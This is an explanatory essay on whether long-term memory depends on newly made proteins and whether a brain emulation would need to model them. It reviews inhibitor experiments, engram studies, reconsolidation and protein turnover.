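# Does memory depend on specific proteins, and does recall require modelling them?

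## What is a stored memory, and what would it mean to read one without its molecules?

A long-term memory is a record of past experience that lasts for days, years or a lifetime and continues to affect an animal's behaviour. Forming one usually requires new protein. Protein synthesis inhibitors, such as anisomycin, are drugs that temporarily stop cells from producing protein, and an animal given one during or shortly after training tends not to form a lasting memory of the training. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) note in *What are memories made of?*, a survey of 312 neuroscientists, that the same treatment has no effect on recall when given six or more days after training.

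These two findings raise a puzzle for brain emulation, which aims to reproduce the internal workings of a particular brain in a computer model. If memory depends on proteins, it seems that the model would have to simulate them to remember anything, making an already enormous calculation far larger. But if recall can happen without them, a much simpler model might be enough. To decide between these possibilities, we need to know in what sense memory "depends" on proteins, and that requires a little biology.

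### Neurons, synapses and the making of protein

A neuron is a cell that signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches the end of the neuron's output fibre, the terminal there releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter into the narrow gap between it and the next cell. Receptor proteins on the far side bind the neurotransmitter and let charged particles into the receiving neuron. The whole junction is called a synapse. Most excitatory synapses, which push the receiving neuron towards firing, sit on dendritic spines, small protrusions on that neuron's branches. A synapse's strength is the size of the electrical response that one incoming spike produces.

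Glutamate is the main excitatory neurotransmitter. Among its receptors, AMPA receptors carry most of the ordinary signal, while NMDA receptors stay blocked by a magnesium ion until the receiving neuron is already strongly excited. The ion then leaves, and calcium flows in and sets off the chemical reactions that strengthen the synapse.

To make a protein, a cell copies the relevant gene, a stretch of DNA, into messenger RNA. Molecular machines called ribosomes then read the messenger RNA and link amino acids into the protein it specifies. Anisomycin blocks this last step. It does not remove the receptors and channels the cell has already made, and without those a brain could not recall a memory or keep the body breathing. The drug experiments therefore concern only new protein, whereas the question about emulation concerns all the protein in the brain, old and new.

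### Early and late long-term potentiation

Most thinking about how experience alters synapses starts from long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting strengthening of synapses after intense stimulation. In slices of hippocampus, a brain region that many kinds of memory require, one short burst of high-frequency pulses strengthens synapses for around three hours. After three bursts ten minutes apart, the strengthening outlasts a typical eight-hour slice experiment, and in living animals it can last for months. According to *State Based Model of Long-Term Potentiation and Synaptic Tagging and Capture*, the extra bursts make the same change last longer but do not make individual synapses any stronger.

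Early LTP uses proteins that are already present. Enzymes called kinases become active, and AMPA receptors move to the cell surface. Late LTP normally needs new protein, which the neuron makes first from messenger RNA near the synapse and later from RNA newly copied from its genes. *Temporal Profiling of Gene Networks Associated with the Late Phase* describes this sequence and mentions one recorded case of LTP that stayed stable for a year.

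As with behaviour, the effect of protein synthesis inhibitors on late LTP depends on timing. They disrupt it when present before and during the stimulation, but not when applied afterwards. *Calcium/calmodulin-dependent kinase IV contributes to translation-dependent early synaptic potentiation* gives this summary, but its own experiments complicate it, because the inhibitors weakened even the early phase in the mouse anterior cingulate cortex. Lasting LTP also doesn't always require protein synthesis. Villers, Godaux and Ris (2012), in *Long-Lasting LTP Requires Neither Repeated Trains for Its Induction Nor Protein Synthesis*, got more than eight hours of LTP from a single train of pulses, and neither anisomycin nor cycloheximide affected it.

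Early and late LTP correspond usefully but loosely to short-term memory, which lasts minutes to hours, and long-term memory. Consolidation, the process by which a new and fragile memory becomes lasting, would correspond to the passage from early to late LTP. The parallel is loose because experimenters induce LTP in a bundle of fibres, whereas a memory involves particular cells in many places at once.

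### Finding the cells that hold a memory

The German zoologist Richard Semon introduced the word engram in 1904 for the lasting physical change that an experience leaves in the brain. Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020), in *Memory engrams*, keep close to Semon's meaning and add that "an engram is not yet a memory". The engram provides the physical conditions for a memory, and remembering happens when a cue reactivates the engram. They define engram cells as neurons that are activated and changed by learning, and that produce recall when a later encounter with part of the original situation reactivates them.

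For most of the twentieth century, nobody could distinguish such cells from their neighbours. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) did so in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, and much later work on engrams uses versions of their method. It relies on *c-fos*, a gene that neurons switch on within minutes of strong activity. The researchers used mice with added DNA in which the control region of *c-fos* drives production of tTA, a protein whose only function here is to turn on the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a channel that opens under blue light and makes the neuron fire. They injected a virus carrying the channelrhodopsin-2 gene into the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only a few per cent of cells respond to any one place.

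Doxycycline, a drug added to the mouse's food, controls when cells can be labelled. While the mouse eats it, tTA cannot bind its target, so no cell acquires the channel. When researchers remove the drug, cells active enough to switch on *c-fos* become sensitive to light. Labelling stops when they put the drug back.

The mice first spent five days visiting chamber A, where they hardly froze whether the light was on or off. Freezing, a motionless crouch, is how a mouse shows fear. The team then withdrew the doxycycline for two days and gave the mice foot shocks paired with a tone in chamber B. After putting the drug back in the food, the team returned the mice to A, where they froze when the light came on, even though they had never been shocked there.

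Several control groups narrow down why. Mice that visited B without a shock had just as many labelled cells, but light did not make them freeze. Light also had no effect on shocked mice whose cells carried only a fluorescent marker. The most informative group had its cells labelled in a harmless third chamber, C, and was shocked in B with the labelling off. These mice had a fear memory and light-sensitive cells, but those cells had not been labelled while the fear memory formed, and light again produced no significant freezing. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe a later test in which stimulating labelled cells did not cause freezing if the experimenters had prevented the learning by silencing the next hippocampal region, CA1, during training.

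At first, light made the mice freeze about 15% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for mice that return to the place where they got the shock. Shortening the labelling window to one day, which reduced the number of irrelevant cells labelled, raised the figure to about 25%, and stimulating both sides of the brain raised it to about 35%. This much freezing is perhaps surprising, because light makes all the labelled cells fire together in a crude rhythm.

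The experiment shows that activating certain cells is enough to trigger a learned response. It doesn't show what changed inside or between those cells. Because the light activates the whole cell, the change could be stronger synapses, new connections, altered excitability or some molecule in the nucleus. Freezing is also a very coarse measure of what a mouse remembers.

The same method shows why short-term and long-term memory are hard to distinguish. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, mice received training so weak that a day later they showed no sign of remembering which of two objects the experimenters had moved. Shining light on the connections of the tagged cells restored the preference for the moved object, so some trace of the memory had lasted the day even though the mice had seemed to forget.

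### Four meanings of "memory depends on proteins"

Storage differs from encoding, consolidation and recall, and Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, criticize much research on the molecular mechanisms of memory for conflating them. The claim that memory depends on proteins is ambiguous for this reason. It may mean that the brain needs proteins to form a memory, to keep it, or to recall it. It may also mean that the proteins are themselves the code, so that a difference between two memories consists in a difference in the state of certain proteins.

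A protein can help form a memory without storing it or encoding its content, and the protein that *c-fos* encodes is a likely example. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) report in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* that mice lacking the gene in their nervous system do badly at learning to fear a place, and that blocking production of the protein in the adult hippocampus impairs consolidation. This is good evidence that the protein helps form memories. But it appears only briefly after activity, so it is a poor candidate for what holds a memory for a year, and nothing in those experiments suggests that its structure encodes which chamber was dangerous.

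Maintenance, whatever keeps an established memory in place, is harder to think about because cells continually break down and replace their molecules. A memory might need a steady supply of some protein for as long as it lasts, even if no individual molecule carries any of the memory's content.

Recall needs proteins, since every spike depends on protein channels. The question is whether it needs anything from them beyond their effect on electrical signalling.

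The claim about code is the strongest of the four, and theories disagree about it. One view is that synapses store memories as a pattern of connections and strengths. Mace and colleagues point out that this view treats ion channels as supportive machinery. Receptors fall in between, because their number at a synapse helps set its strength, and they carry content only through that strength. A rival view is that the memory is stored inside the cell, in RNA or in chemical marks on DNA. If that were right, a model of synapses alone might omit the memory entirely.

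A stored memory can fairly be compared to a handwritten letter. The writer needs a pen and wet ink, and the dry ink has to stay on the paper, but the message is in the arrangement of the marks, which someone could copy in pencil or type into a computer. Taking the pen away halfway through would ruin the letter, but it wouldn't show that the pen contained the message.

A memory differs from a written letter in important ways. The brain keeps replacing the molecules that store a memory, whereas ink stays on the page. The synapses that hold a memory are also used to read it, while a reader's eyes are separate from the page. Recall may also make a memory fragile for a time, so that it has to restabilise, which neuroscientists call reconsolidation. Finally, we know the alphabet a letter uses, but Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues observe that memory research has no agreed equivalent of the codon,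 the three-letter unit in which DNA specifies a protein.

### Decoding a memory and running one

"Reading a memory" is also ambiguous. It can mean decoding, in which an observer works out what a memory contains from measurements of the brain, or emulated recall, in which a running model of the brain receives a cue and produces the remembered response. Emulated recall doesn't require anyone to know how the brain encodes the memory.

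Some decoding already works, though on easier material than a dormant engram. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) trained a model to translate brain activity into written descriptions of videos that people were watching, and it also worked for videos they were recalling. In the recall cases, the person's brain had already found the memory and turned it into activity. The group Aspirational Neuroscience offers $100,000 for decoding one "non-trivial" memory without such activity, from a static map of synaptic connections. At an expert panel on the prize, which Brain Inspired published as *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025), one speaker guessed that researchers would struggle to read anything from even a complete map of a mouse brain. Another wanted a method that could tell one of an animal's memories from another, rather than only prove that the animal had learned something.

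To decode a single fact, an observer might need only a small part of the brain but would have to understand the code. An emulation could work without anyone understanding the code, but it needs enough of the brain for the cue to reach the engram and for the engram to drive a response. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues presumed that emulation would also require much more of the stored information to survive. The neuroscientists they surveyed gave the two similar probabilities, with a median of 41% that at least some memories could in theory be decoded from an ideally preserved brain, and 40% that the structure of such a brain would allow an emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The answers about decoding clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median reflects a split among respondents more than a shared view. Only about one in thirteen of the invited neuroscientists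 replied.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical ...". A simulation need only match the outputs. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up. An emulation would draw on the memory trace itself, or report that there was none.

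Everything here hangs on the chosen level. A model that works above the level of molecules uses effective parameters, numbers that sum up what many molecules do to a neuron's signalling. The standard example is the average strength of a synapse, which is roughly

strength = *n* × *p* × *q*

where *n* is the number of sites that can release neurotransmitter, *p* is the chance that a site releases a packet when a spike arrives, and *q* is the response to one packet. Suppose *q* is 0.5 millivolts. A synapse with five sites and a release chance of 0.4 has a strength of 1 millivolt, and so does one with ten sites and a chance of 0.2. The molecules differ and the average is the same. The responses of the second synapse will scatter more from one spike to the next, however, so a model that keeps only the average has thrown something away. Whether what it throws away matters for memory is a matter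 for experiment, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs among the field's central unsolved problems.

The first question in the title, whether memory depends on specific proteins, has two parts. One is whether the brain needs a given protein to write, keep or recall a memory. The other is whether the protein's own state carries content that the pattern and strength of connections do not. The second question, whether recall requires modelling those proteins, is whether an emulation that started from the right connections and effective parameters, with no individual proteins in it, would respond to a cue as the original brain would have done.

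Even if the answer to this last question is yes, proteins might be unavoidable in two other tasks. The first is finding the right parameters, which may require measuring proteins in the real brain even if the model never simulates them. The second is forming new memories. An emulation that does this as well as recalling old ones needs a rule for changing its own synapses, and in a living brain proteins largely carry out those changes.

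## When does a memory need newly made protein?

Experiments with protein synthesis inhibitors test different stages of memory depending on when the drug acts. Around the time of training, the drug interferes with forming the memory. Several days later, the memory has already formed, so the drug can only interfere with keeping it. A dose shortly before the memory test can be used to study recall, and a dose just after the test can be used to study what the brain does to a memory it has just recalled.

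### Around the time of training

According to Deutsch in *The Physiological Basis of Memory*, the work began with the idea that storing a memory was somehow connected with making protein. Researchers first used puromycin, an antibiotic that attaches to a half-built protein and makes the ribosome release it too early.

Agranoff, Davis and Brink (1966), in *Chemical Studies on Memory Fixation in Goldfish*, gave puromycin to fish that had just learned to avoid a shock. A light came on at one end of a tank, and a shock followed there twenty seconds later. A fish could escape it by swimming over a barrier to the dark end. The fish had twenty trials on the first day and ten more on the fourth. Untreated fish avoided the shock on an average of 2.3 of their first ten trials and 5.3 of the ten on day four. Fish given 170 micrograms of puromycin right after the twentieth trial avoided it on only 2.7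 of the last ten, almost back to their starting level. Fish injected an hour later avoided it on 5.5.

Fish injected with puromycin one minute before training still improved during the session, but on day four they scored 3.3, compared with the 5.5 predicted from their first day's performance. Another inhibitor, acetoxycycloheximide, also impaired the memory when injected immediately after training, but not six hours later. Since the two drugs are chemically unrelated, it is reasonable to attribute their shared effect to the suppression of protein production. However, acetoxycycloheximide suppressed protein production more than puromycin did yet harmed memory less, and Agranoff and colleagues declined to claim a simple correlation between the two effects.

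Davis and Squire (1984) reviewed the existing studies in *Protein synthesis and memory* and reached much the same conclusion as the goldfish work, that animals can learn without new protein but need it for a lasting memory. The pattern extends to invertebrates. *Molecular insights from the crab Neohelice memory model* reports that inhibitors disrupt the crab's lasting memory only when given in the first hours after training.

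A recent experiment suggests that a standard dose of anisomycin doesn't block all protein synthesis. In *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026) gave mice five foot shocks in a chamber, then immediately injected them with saline, anisomycin (150 milligrams per kilogram of body weight), or anisomycin plus cycloheximide, which blocks the ribosome at a different point. Each group had seven to nine mice. Back in the chamber, the mice given anisomycin froze less than the saline mice, and the impairment was stronger in those given both drugs. Anisomycin alone probably leaves enough protein synthesis to support some memory, so when an inhibitor seems to have no effect, the remaining synthesis may be the reason.

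A memory may also have more than one sensitive period. In *A Critical Time Window of Neocortex Modulation for Remote Fear Memory*, rats learned to fear a place and received anisomycin in the prelimbic cortex, part of the frontal lobe, at one of four times. An infusion half an hour after training weakened recall on day 2 but not on day 14. An infusion at 18 hours weakened recall on day 14 but not on day 2. Infusions at 9 or 36 hours affected neither test. So the two-week memory did not need the early burst of protein in this region, and a researcher who infused the drug only at 9 hours would have concluded that the need for protein was already over.

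### Days later

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues claim that inhibiting protein synthesis six or more days after training leaves recall intact, citing only the Davis and Squire review. The six-day figure probably comes from earlier experiments on mice by Josefa and Louis Flexner, whose results were more complicated.

The Flexners trained mice to take the correct arm of a Y-shaped maze to avoid a shock. *Further Observations on Restoration of Memory Lost After Treatment with Puromycin* (Flexner and Flexner, 1969) summarises the earlier results. For three days after training, two injections of puromycin, which mainly reached the hippocampus and the cortex next to it, caused amnesia. From six days on, amnesia required six injections, which spread the drug through the neocortex as well. By six days, then, the memory no longer depended on one region, but puromycin could still cause amnesia, and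 the six injections did so 14 to 19 days after training. Taken at face value, this contradicts the survey's claim.

There are good reasons to doubt that puromycin destroyed the memory by blocking protein synthesis. The memory came back when the Flexners injected the brain with a salt solution, filtered blood serum or plain water. Of 23 mice with older memories, 22 recovered fully and one partly. Among mice given puromycin one day after training, all eight that later received water recovered, while 40 of the 41 that had no further treatment, or only an empty needle, remained amnesic. Puromycin also did not harm memory when cycloheximide, another inhibitor of protein synthesis, was present. A shortage of protein can hardly cause the amnesia if a second drug that produces the same shortage prevents it. The Flexners suspected the unfinished protein fragments that puromycin creates. Cycloheximide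 stops these fragments from forming, and they can linger in the brain for at least two months.

These late puromycin results are therefore weak evidence on whether keeping a memory takes new protein. Results with other drugs are better evidence, and they support the survey's general point, if not its number. Anisomycin had no effect at 36 hours in the rats' prelimbic cortex. *Acid-sensing ion channel 1a regulates the specificity of reconsolidation* reports that in mice, anisomycin in the amygdala, a region central to fear, weakened a memory only if the researchers had first made the animals recall it. Agranoff and colleagues even described established memory in goldfish as stored in a "metabolically inert form".

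A memory that survives a protein synthesis inhibitor could still depend on a protein that was made earlier. The inhibitor interrupts production for a limited time, about five hours in the prelimbic study and up to 48 hours by an estimate from other rodent work. If the protein lasts for weeks, its level would barely fall in that time.

Motor skills look like an exception. Ohbayashi and Picard (2026), in *Gradual consolidation of skilled sequential movements in primary motor cortex*, trained monkeys to touch targets on a screen in repeating sequences of three, which they learned to perform from memory. One monkey had practised its three sequences for 42, 151 and 357 days when the researchers injected anisomycin into its primary motor cortex, the area that sends movement commands to the spinal cord. Errors rose in all three sequences. In the newest, the error rate for the worst-affected movement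 rose by 37 percentage points. The oldest was less affected overall, but the error rate for one of its movements still rose by 30 points. Reaching for targets that lit up in an unpredictable order did not get worse.

These memories were months old, but the monkeys were using them every day, including on the day of the injection. The experiment is therefore at least as relevant to recall as to storage. Performance returned to normal after two or three days of practice, which is about as long as the inhibition may last in the injected area. The monkeys could have been relearning the sequences, or the drug could have been wearing off.

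### During recall

Researchers long treated recall as a passive readout of changes made during learning, and they seldom gave a protein synthesis inhibitor immediately before a test. In *Memory Retrieval Requires Ongoing Protein Synthesis*, Lopez, Gamache and colleagues (2015) trained rats to fear a tone. A day later, they infused the inhibitor anisomycin into the amygdala and played the tone after ten minutes. The rats froze much less than controls. Three hours later, without another infusion, they froze normally, so the memory had remained in place while the rats failed to express it.

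Anisomycin blocks 70–95% of protein synthesis, so the team repeated the test with a more selective drug, rapamycin, which blocks 10–15% by inhibiting mTOR, a regulator of protein production. In the first comparison, of seven treated rats with nine controls, the team called the impairment significant, but the F statistic they reported, 4.35, is just below the usual threshold of 4.60. The impairment appeared again in larger experiments, however.

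Lopez and colleagues also tried to find out what the new protein was for. AMPA receptors move in and out of synapses all the time. They proposed that recall speeds up the receptors' removal, and that the synapse needs newly made helper proteins to put replacements in. If so, preventing the removal should make the new protein unnecessary. They tested this with a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, whose activity triggers the removal, and separately with a peptide that stops AMPA receptors from being drawn into the cell. In both cases, rats that received rapamycin recalled the tone normally.

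Measurements of the receptors partly agreed. Rats impaired by rapamycin had less GluA1, a component of AMPA receptors, at their synapses. The level was normal again three hours later, and it did not drop in rats that received rapamycin without a memory test. But the correlation between GluA1 and freezing was only 0.35, so GluA1 accounted for about an eighth of the variation in freezing between animals.

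If this account is right, recall needs new protein because recalling disturbs the number of receptors at the synapse, and the protein restores it. The protein then contributes to remembering through the strength of the synapse, which is an effective parameter, so an emulation that kept that strength steady during recall would reproduce this effect without simulating protein synthesis.

Ten minutes is very little time for a shortage to develop. A protein from the cell body would have to travel a long way to reach a distant synapse, so Lopez and colleagues suggested that neurons make the critical proteins at the synapse and use them up quickly. The idea that neurons make protein so far from the cell body was once unorthodox but is now well established. Christine Holt, Kelsey Martin, Erin Schuman and Oswald Steward won the 2026 Kavli Prize in Neuroscience for discovering this process, according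 to the Society for Neuroscience (SfN, 2026).

Steward came across local protein synthesis while studying how the brain forms new connections after injury. He told Brodsky (2026), in *The discovery that changed how scientists think about memory*, that his group used radioactive amino acids to follow protein production and expected the signal to increase in the cell bodies, but it appeared elsewhere. Under an electron microscope, the group saw clusters of ribosomes beside the synapses on dendritic spines. Holt's evidence for local synthesis was that growing output fibres in the developing brain could still find their way after she cut them off from the cell body.

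Learning has to change some of a neuron's thousands of synapses without changing their neighbours. If the cell body made all the protein and shipped it out, Steward said, there would be "this huge traffic jam". With local synthesis, the neuron instead keeps messenger RNA near its synapses and makes protein where it is needed. This doesn't imply that the proteins encode the memory. Two synapses could make identical proteins from the same messenger RNA, and the memories would differ in which synapse had made the proteins.

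Results from other laboratories conflict on whether recall needs new protein. Pereyra, Katche and colleagues (2018), in *mTORC1 controls long-term memory retrieval*, used inhibitory avoidance, in which a rat gets a shock for stepping down from a platform and afterwards hesitates to step down. Rats given rapamycin in the hippocampus shortly before a test 1, 7 or 14 days after training stepped down sooner, but they remembered normally five hours later. Emetine, a general inhibitor of protein synthesis, had a similar effect at one day. The table lists these results with others in rats.

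| Memory tested | Drug and region | Time before test | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a tone | Anisomycin or rapamycin, amygdala | 10 minutes | Impaired | Lopez and colleagues |
| Fear of a tone | Rapamycin, amygdala | 15 minutes | Normal | Earlier study discussed by Lopez and colleagues |
| Fear of a place | Rapamycin, hippocampus | 30 minutes | Normal | Earlier study discussed by Lopez and colleagues |
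| Inhibitory avoidance | Rapamycin, hippocampus | 15 or 40 minutes | Impaired | Pereyra and colleagues |
| Inhibitory avoidance | Rapamycin, hippocampus | 3 hours | Normal | Pereyra and colleagues |
| Location of objects | Rapamycin, hippocampus | 30 minutes | Impaired | Pereyra and colleagues |

Lopez and colleagues suggest that with a delay longer than ten minutes, some new proteins may have time to reach the synapse. This is hard to believe, because later results showed that rapamycin still worked after 40 minutes in the hippocampus. Dose and brain region may matter more, but they can't explain the results of *Differential requirements of hippocampal de novo protein and mRNA synthesis*. In that study, anisomycin in the hippocampus before the test didn't affect whether rats recognised a familiar place, but it did impair them in a maze where they had to remember which arms they had chosen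 six hours earlier, so the task evidently matters too. One guess is that some kinds of recall disturb the receptors more than others and so leave more to repair.

The age of the memory also matters. Pereyra and colleagues found that rapamycin in the hippocampus had no effect on recall two hours or 28 days after training. By 28 days, this memory may no longer have needed the hippocampus, since drugs that shut the hippocampus down also have no effect then. Because recall was impaired at 7 and 14 days, the survey's statement about six or more days can hold only if the drug has worn off by the time of the test.

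### After recall

Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) gave the best-known demonstration of reconsolidation in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*. They trained rats to fear a tone, played the tone again either 1 or 14 days later as a reminder, and then infused anisomycin into the amygdala. The rats showed much less fear on later tests. Rats kept the memory if they received the drug without a reminder, or six hours after one.

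The control without a reminder matters most because the drug, dose and region were the same, and only the recent use of the memory differed. The result also made it harder to think of consolidation as something that happens to a memory only once.

Many later experiments had similar results. *Protein degradation and protein synthesis in long-term memory formation* lists experiments that disrupted fear, taste and spatial memories after recall. Some of the effects are large. In *Linking New Information to a Reactivated Memory Requires Consolidation and Not Reconsolidation*, rats that had received a shock in one place were reminded of it in another and immediately injected with anisomycin. A week later they took an average of 73 seconds to enter the shock chamber in the second place, compared with 354 seconds for rats given a harmless injection. The rats given anisomycin were also amnesic for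 the original place. Each group had only eight rats.

Inhibitors also sometimes clearly fail to disrupt memory after recall. The same review reports that they had no effect on inhibitory avoidance when given in the hippocampus, or on taste aversion when given in the insular cortex. In *Inhibition of prefrontal protein synthesis following recall does not disrupt memory*, rats received 250 micrograms of anisomycin in the prefrontal cortex after recalling a fear memory and still remembered it well afterwards. That dose blocks more than 90% of synthesis and is enough to prevent consolidation, so it was probably not too weak. It is more likely that the memory does not restabilise in that region, or that the reminder had not made it fragile.

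Recall does not always destabilise a memory, and whether it does seems to depend on what the animal encounters during the reminder. *CaMKII modulates memory destabilization* describes earlier work on object recognition in rats, in which blocking protein synthesis in the hippocampus after a reminder that included an unfamiliar object caused amnesia. Evidence from people is weaker still, because the doses of anisomycin or cycloheximide that cause amnesia in animals would be severely toxic to them. Researchers have instead used propranolol, a safe drug that affects protein synthesis only indirectly, and *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* reports that its effect on fear did not last.

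As with recall, the brain seems to need new protein because it has just broken down existing protein. *Activity Dependent Protein Degradation Is Critical for the Formation and Stability* describes rats that received anisomycin in the amygdala after a reminder and later showed impaired memory. Adding a drug that blocks protein breakdown protected the memory. This suggests that the synapse doesn't need new proteins if the old ones stay in place.

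### The silencing objection

All of these experiments rest on the assumption that neurons keep signalling normally when their protein synthesis is blocked. Sharma, Nargang and Dickson (2012) infused anisomycin into the hippocampus of anaesthetised rats, at doses used in memory research, and recorded electrical activity there. The drug strongly suppressed both spontaneous activity and the response to stimulation, and in some cases abolished them. Neither cell death nor seizure-like activity explained the suppression. Cycloheximide also suppressed activity, and the suppression from anisomycin was greater when it had blocked protein synthesis more completely.

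This offers another explanation for nearly every positive result so far. If consolidation depends on neurons continuing to fire in certain patterns for hours after training, silencing them then would prevent it whether or not the synapses needed new protein. A silenced amygdala also could not produce freezing, and the fear would return as the drug wore off, much as Lopez and colleagues observed. The narrow time windows don't rule this out, because activity might also be necessary only during narrow windows.

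Besides silencing, anisomycin activates kinases, alters neurotransmitter levels and can kill cells, and these effects might also explain the memory loss. *The computational nature of memory modification* mentions that inhibitors may block the proteins that normally limit synthesis, and so could even increase it. Rainbow's 1978 review, *Role of RNA and Protein Synthesis in Memory Formation*, had already concluded that the experiments up to then neither supported nor refuted the hypothesis that protein synthesis is directly involved in establishing a memory.

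Some sceptics think the memory forms even when protein synthesis is blocked. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* argues that the drug puts the brain into an unusual internal state during learning, and that recall later fails because the state has changed. The main evidence is that a second dose shortly before the test can bring the memory back. *Memory Integration as a Challenge to the Consolidation/Reconsolidation Hypothesis* reports new memories in animals with more than 80% of synthesis blocked, if they had some help with retrieval. An early hint came from *Memory in mice analyzed with antibiotics* (1967), which describes memories that reappeared some days after treatment with acetoxycycloheximide.

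Pereyra and colleagues tested whether a mismatch in drug state explains poor recall by giving some rats rapamycin both after training and before the test. These rats still remembered poorly, so a mismatch is unlikely to explain why recall fails when rapamycin is given only before the test. The result is weaker evidence about rapamycin given only after training, because the dose before the test impairs recall by itself and could have hidden any benefit from matching the two states. Whether an inhibitor prevents a memory from forming or makes it unreachable is a separate question, better addressed by experiments that stimulate engram cells directly.

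The replies to the silencing objection are good but incomplete. In *Phencyclidine Disrupts Neural Coordination and Cognitive Control by Dysregulating Translation*, injecting anisomycin into the abdomen at 60 milligrams per kilogram did not change the firing of single neurons or the coordination between them. But that dose is well below the 150 milligrams per kilogram that Kim and colleagues gave their mice, and a drug that spreads through the whole body may be more dilute in the brain than one infused directly into it.

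Ohbayashi and Picard compared anisomycin with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. Muscimol made the monkeys' reaches inaccurate both in the memorised sequences and in the task with visible targets. Anisomycin impaired only the memorised sequences, where the monkeys often reached in the wrong direction. Firing rates in 45 neurons recorded after the anisomycin injections also looked normal compared with those in 62 neurons recorded before. But these cells were one to two millimetres from the injection site, so the experiment can't rule out that anisomycin silenced neurons closer to it.

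The rat studies of recall contain similar evidence. In the study by Pereyra and colleagues, rapamycin did not affect a two-hour-old memory, although one might expect it to if it had simply switched the hippocampus off. In the experiments of Lopez and colleagues, keeping AMPA receptors in place restored the fear, which is hard to explain if rapamycin had silenced the amygdala.

According to *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, researchers can now block protein synthesis in one type of cell in a living animal, and doing so after learning still impairs long-term memory. This makes it much less likely that the classic results came from a drug's unrelated side effects. Silencing remains a possible explanation, because Sharma and colleagues concluded that signalling itself depends on protein synthesis. If they are right, even a perfectly specific inhibitor would reduce the cells' signalling.

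The evidence that storing a lasting memory normally requires new protein is therefore strong, because it comes from many species and from drugs that work in different ways. But the experiments have not cleanly separated the protein needed for storage from the protein needed to keep neurons active. The evidence that recall requires new protein is weaker. It varies with the task and comes from small groups of rats, and the best explanation for it involves the upkeep of receptors. An established memory survives anisomycin when nobody has prompted the animal to recall it. This finding is no weaker if the drug also silenced the region, because the memory would then have outlasted an interruption of local activity as well as a pause in making protein.

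## How can a memory outlast the proteins that hold it?

A memory can survive a few hours without new protein because most of the old protein is still there. This doesn't explain memories that last for months, because by then the neuron has replaced nearly all the proteins at its synapses.

### How fast synaptic proteins disappear

Biologists measure protein turnover by giving cells or animals amino acids that contain a heavier form of carbon or nitrogen. New proteins then weigh more than old ones, and the ratio of the two shows how much of a protein the cell has replaced. *Metabolic Turnover of Synaptic Proteins* (Cohen, Zuchman and colleagues, 2013) used this method in cultured rat neurons to estimate half-lives for 191 synaptic proteins. The median was 3.7 days, and the range was 17 hours to more than 23 days.

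Proteins last longer in a living brain. Fornasiero, Mandad and colleagues (2018), in *Precisely measured protein lifetimes in the mouse brain reveal differences across tissues*, found half-lives of mostly 3 to 13 days in the mouse cortex, and about 9 or 10 days for glutamate receptors. Mohar, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *DELTA*, labelled proteins with dyes. Their figures, converted to half-lives, are about 8 to 12 days for PSD-95, a scaffold protein that anchors receptors at the synapse. GluA2, a component of AMPA receptors, had a half-life of only 2.4 to 4.9 days in one layer of the hippocampal region CA1. GluA2 turnover sped up when mice learned a new rule for getting water.

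The fraction of the original molecules left after *t* days is

fraction left = (1/2)^(*t* / half-life)

If a protein has a half-life of three days, which is at the short end for a living brain, then after 30 days, or ten half-lives, about 0.1% of the original molecules are left. If the half-life is ten days, an eighth are left after 30 days, but only about one in a hundred billion after a year. According to *Subunit exchange enhances information retention by CaMKII in dendritic spines*, the number of molecules involved in a synapse's chemical reactions ranges from single digits to a few hundred, so almost certainly none of the originals would be left after a year.

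However, some synapses keep copies of PSD-95 for months, while mice forget most things within days or weeks, as Morris, Bulovaite and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sequential replacement of PSD95 subunits in postsynaptic supercomplexes*. A mouse's memory therefore may not always outlast the proteins that hold it. But it is hard to see how proteins that last for months could account for an old person's memories of childhood.

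### Replacing molecules one at a time

Francis Crick (1984) offered a solution in *Memory and molecular turnover*, a letter to *Nature*. He suggested that synaptic molecules could be "replaced with new material, one at a time, without altering the overall state" (quoted in Rudy, 2026, *Oligomer logic of memory molecules*).

Crick based this idea on DNA, as Meagher (2014) explains in *'Memory and molecular turnover,' 30 years after inception*. Cells attach small chemical marks called methyl groups to matching places on the two strands of DNA. If one strand loses its mark, an enzyme recognises the half-marked site and restores the missing mark. Crick's synaptic protein would have two identical halves, each able to carry a phosphate group. When one half broke down, a new half without a phosphate would take its place. An enzyme would then add a phosphate to the new half, but only if the other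 half had one. The pair would therefore stay marked or unmarked even after the cell had replaced both halves many times.

The scheme fails if the old half breaks down before the enzyme has marked the new one. Suppose each half has a half-life of three days. If the enzyme takes an hour on average, a pair will keep its mark for about seven and a half months, but if it takes a minute, the mark will last about 37 years. Simulations in *A New Principle for Information Storage in an Enzymatic Pathway Model* showed a similarly steep dependence on the rates. With Crick's mechanism in place, turnover limited memory to about an hour when proteins lasted a minute, and to more than six months when they lasted an hour.

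Morris and colleagues have since observed piecemeal replacement in the mouse brain. They injected a dye that attached to nearly all the PSD-95 present, waited a week, and used a second dye to label the PSD-95 made in the meantime. Of the protein complexes they examined, 56% contained only old PSD-95, 32% only new, and 12% a mixture. In material from synapses, 27% were mixed. So at least some complexes replace their copies one at a time, as Crick supposed. They did not test whether an old copy passes any mark on to its new partner, which is the step that would preserve a memory.

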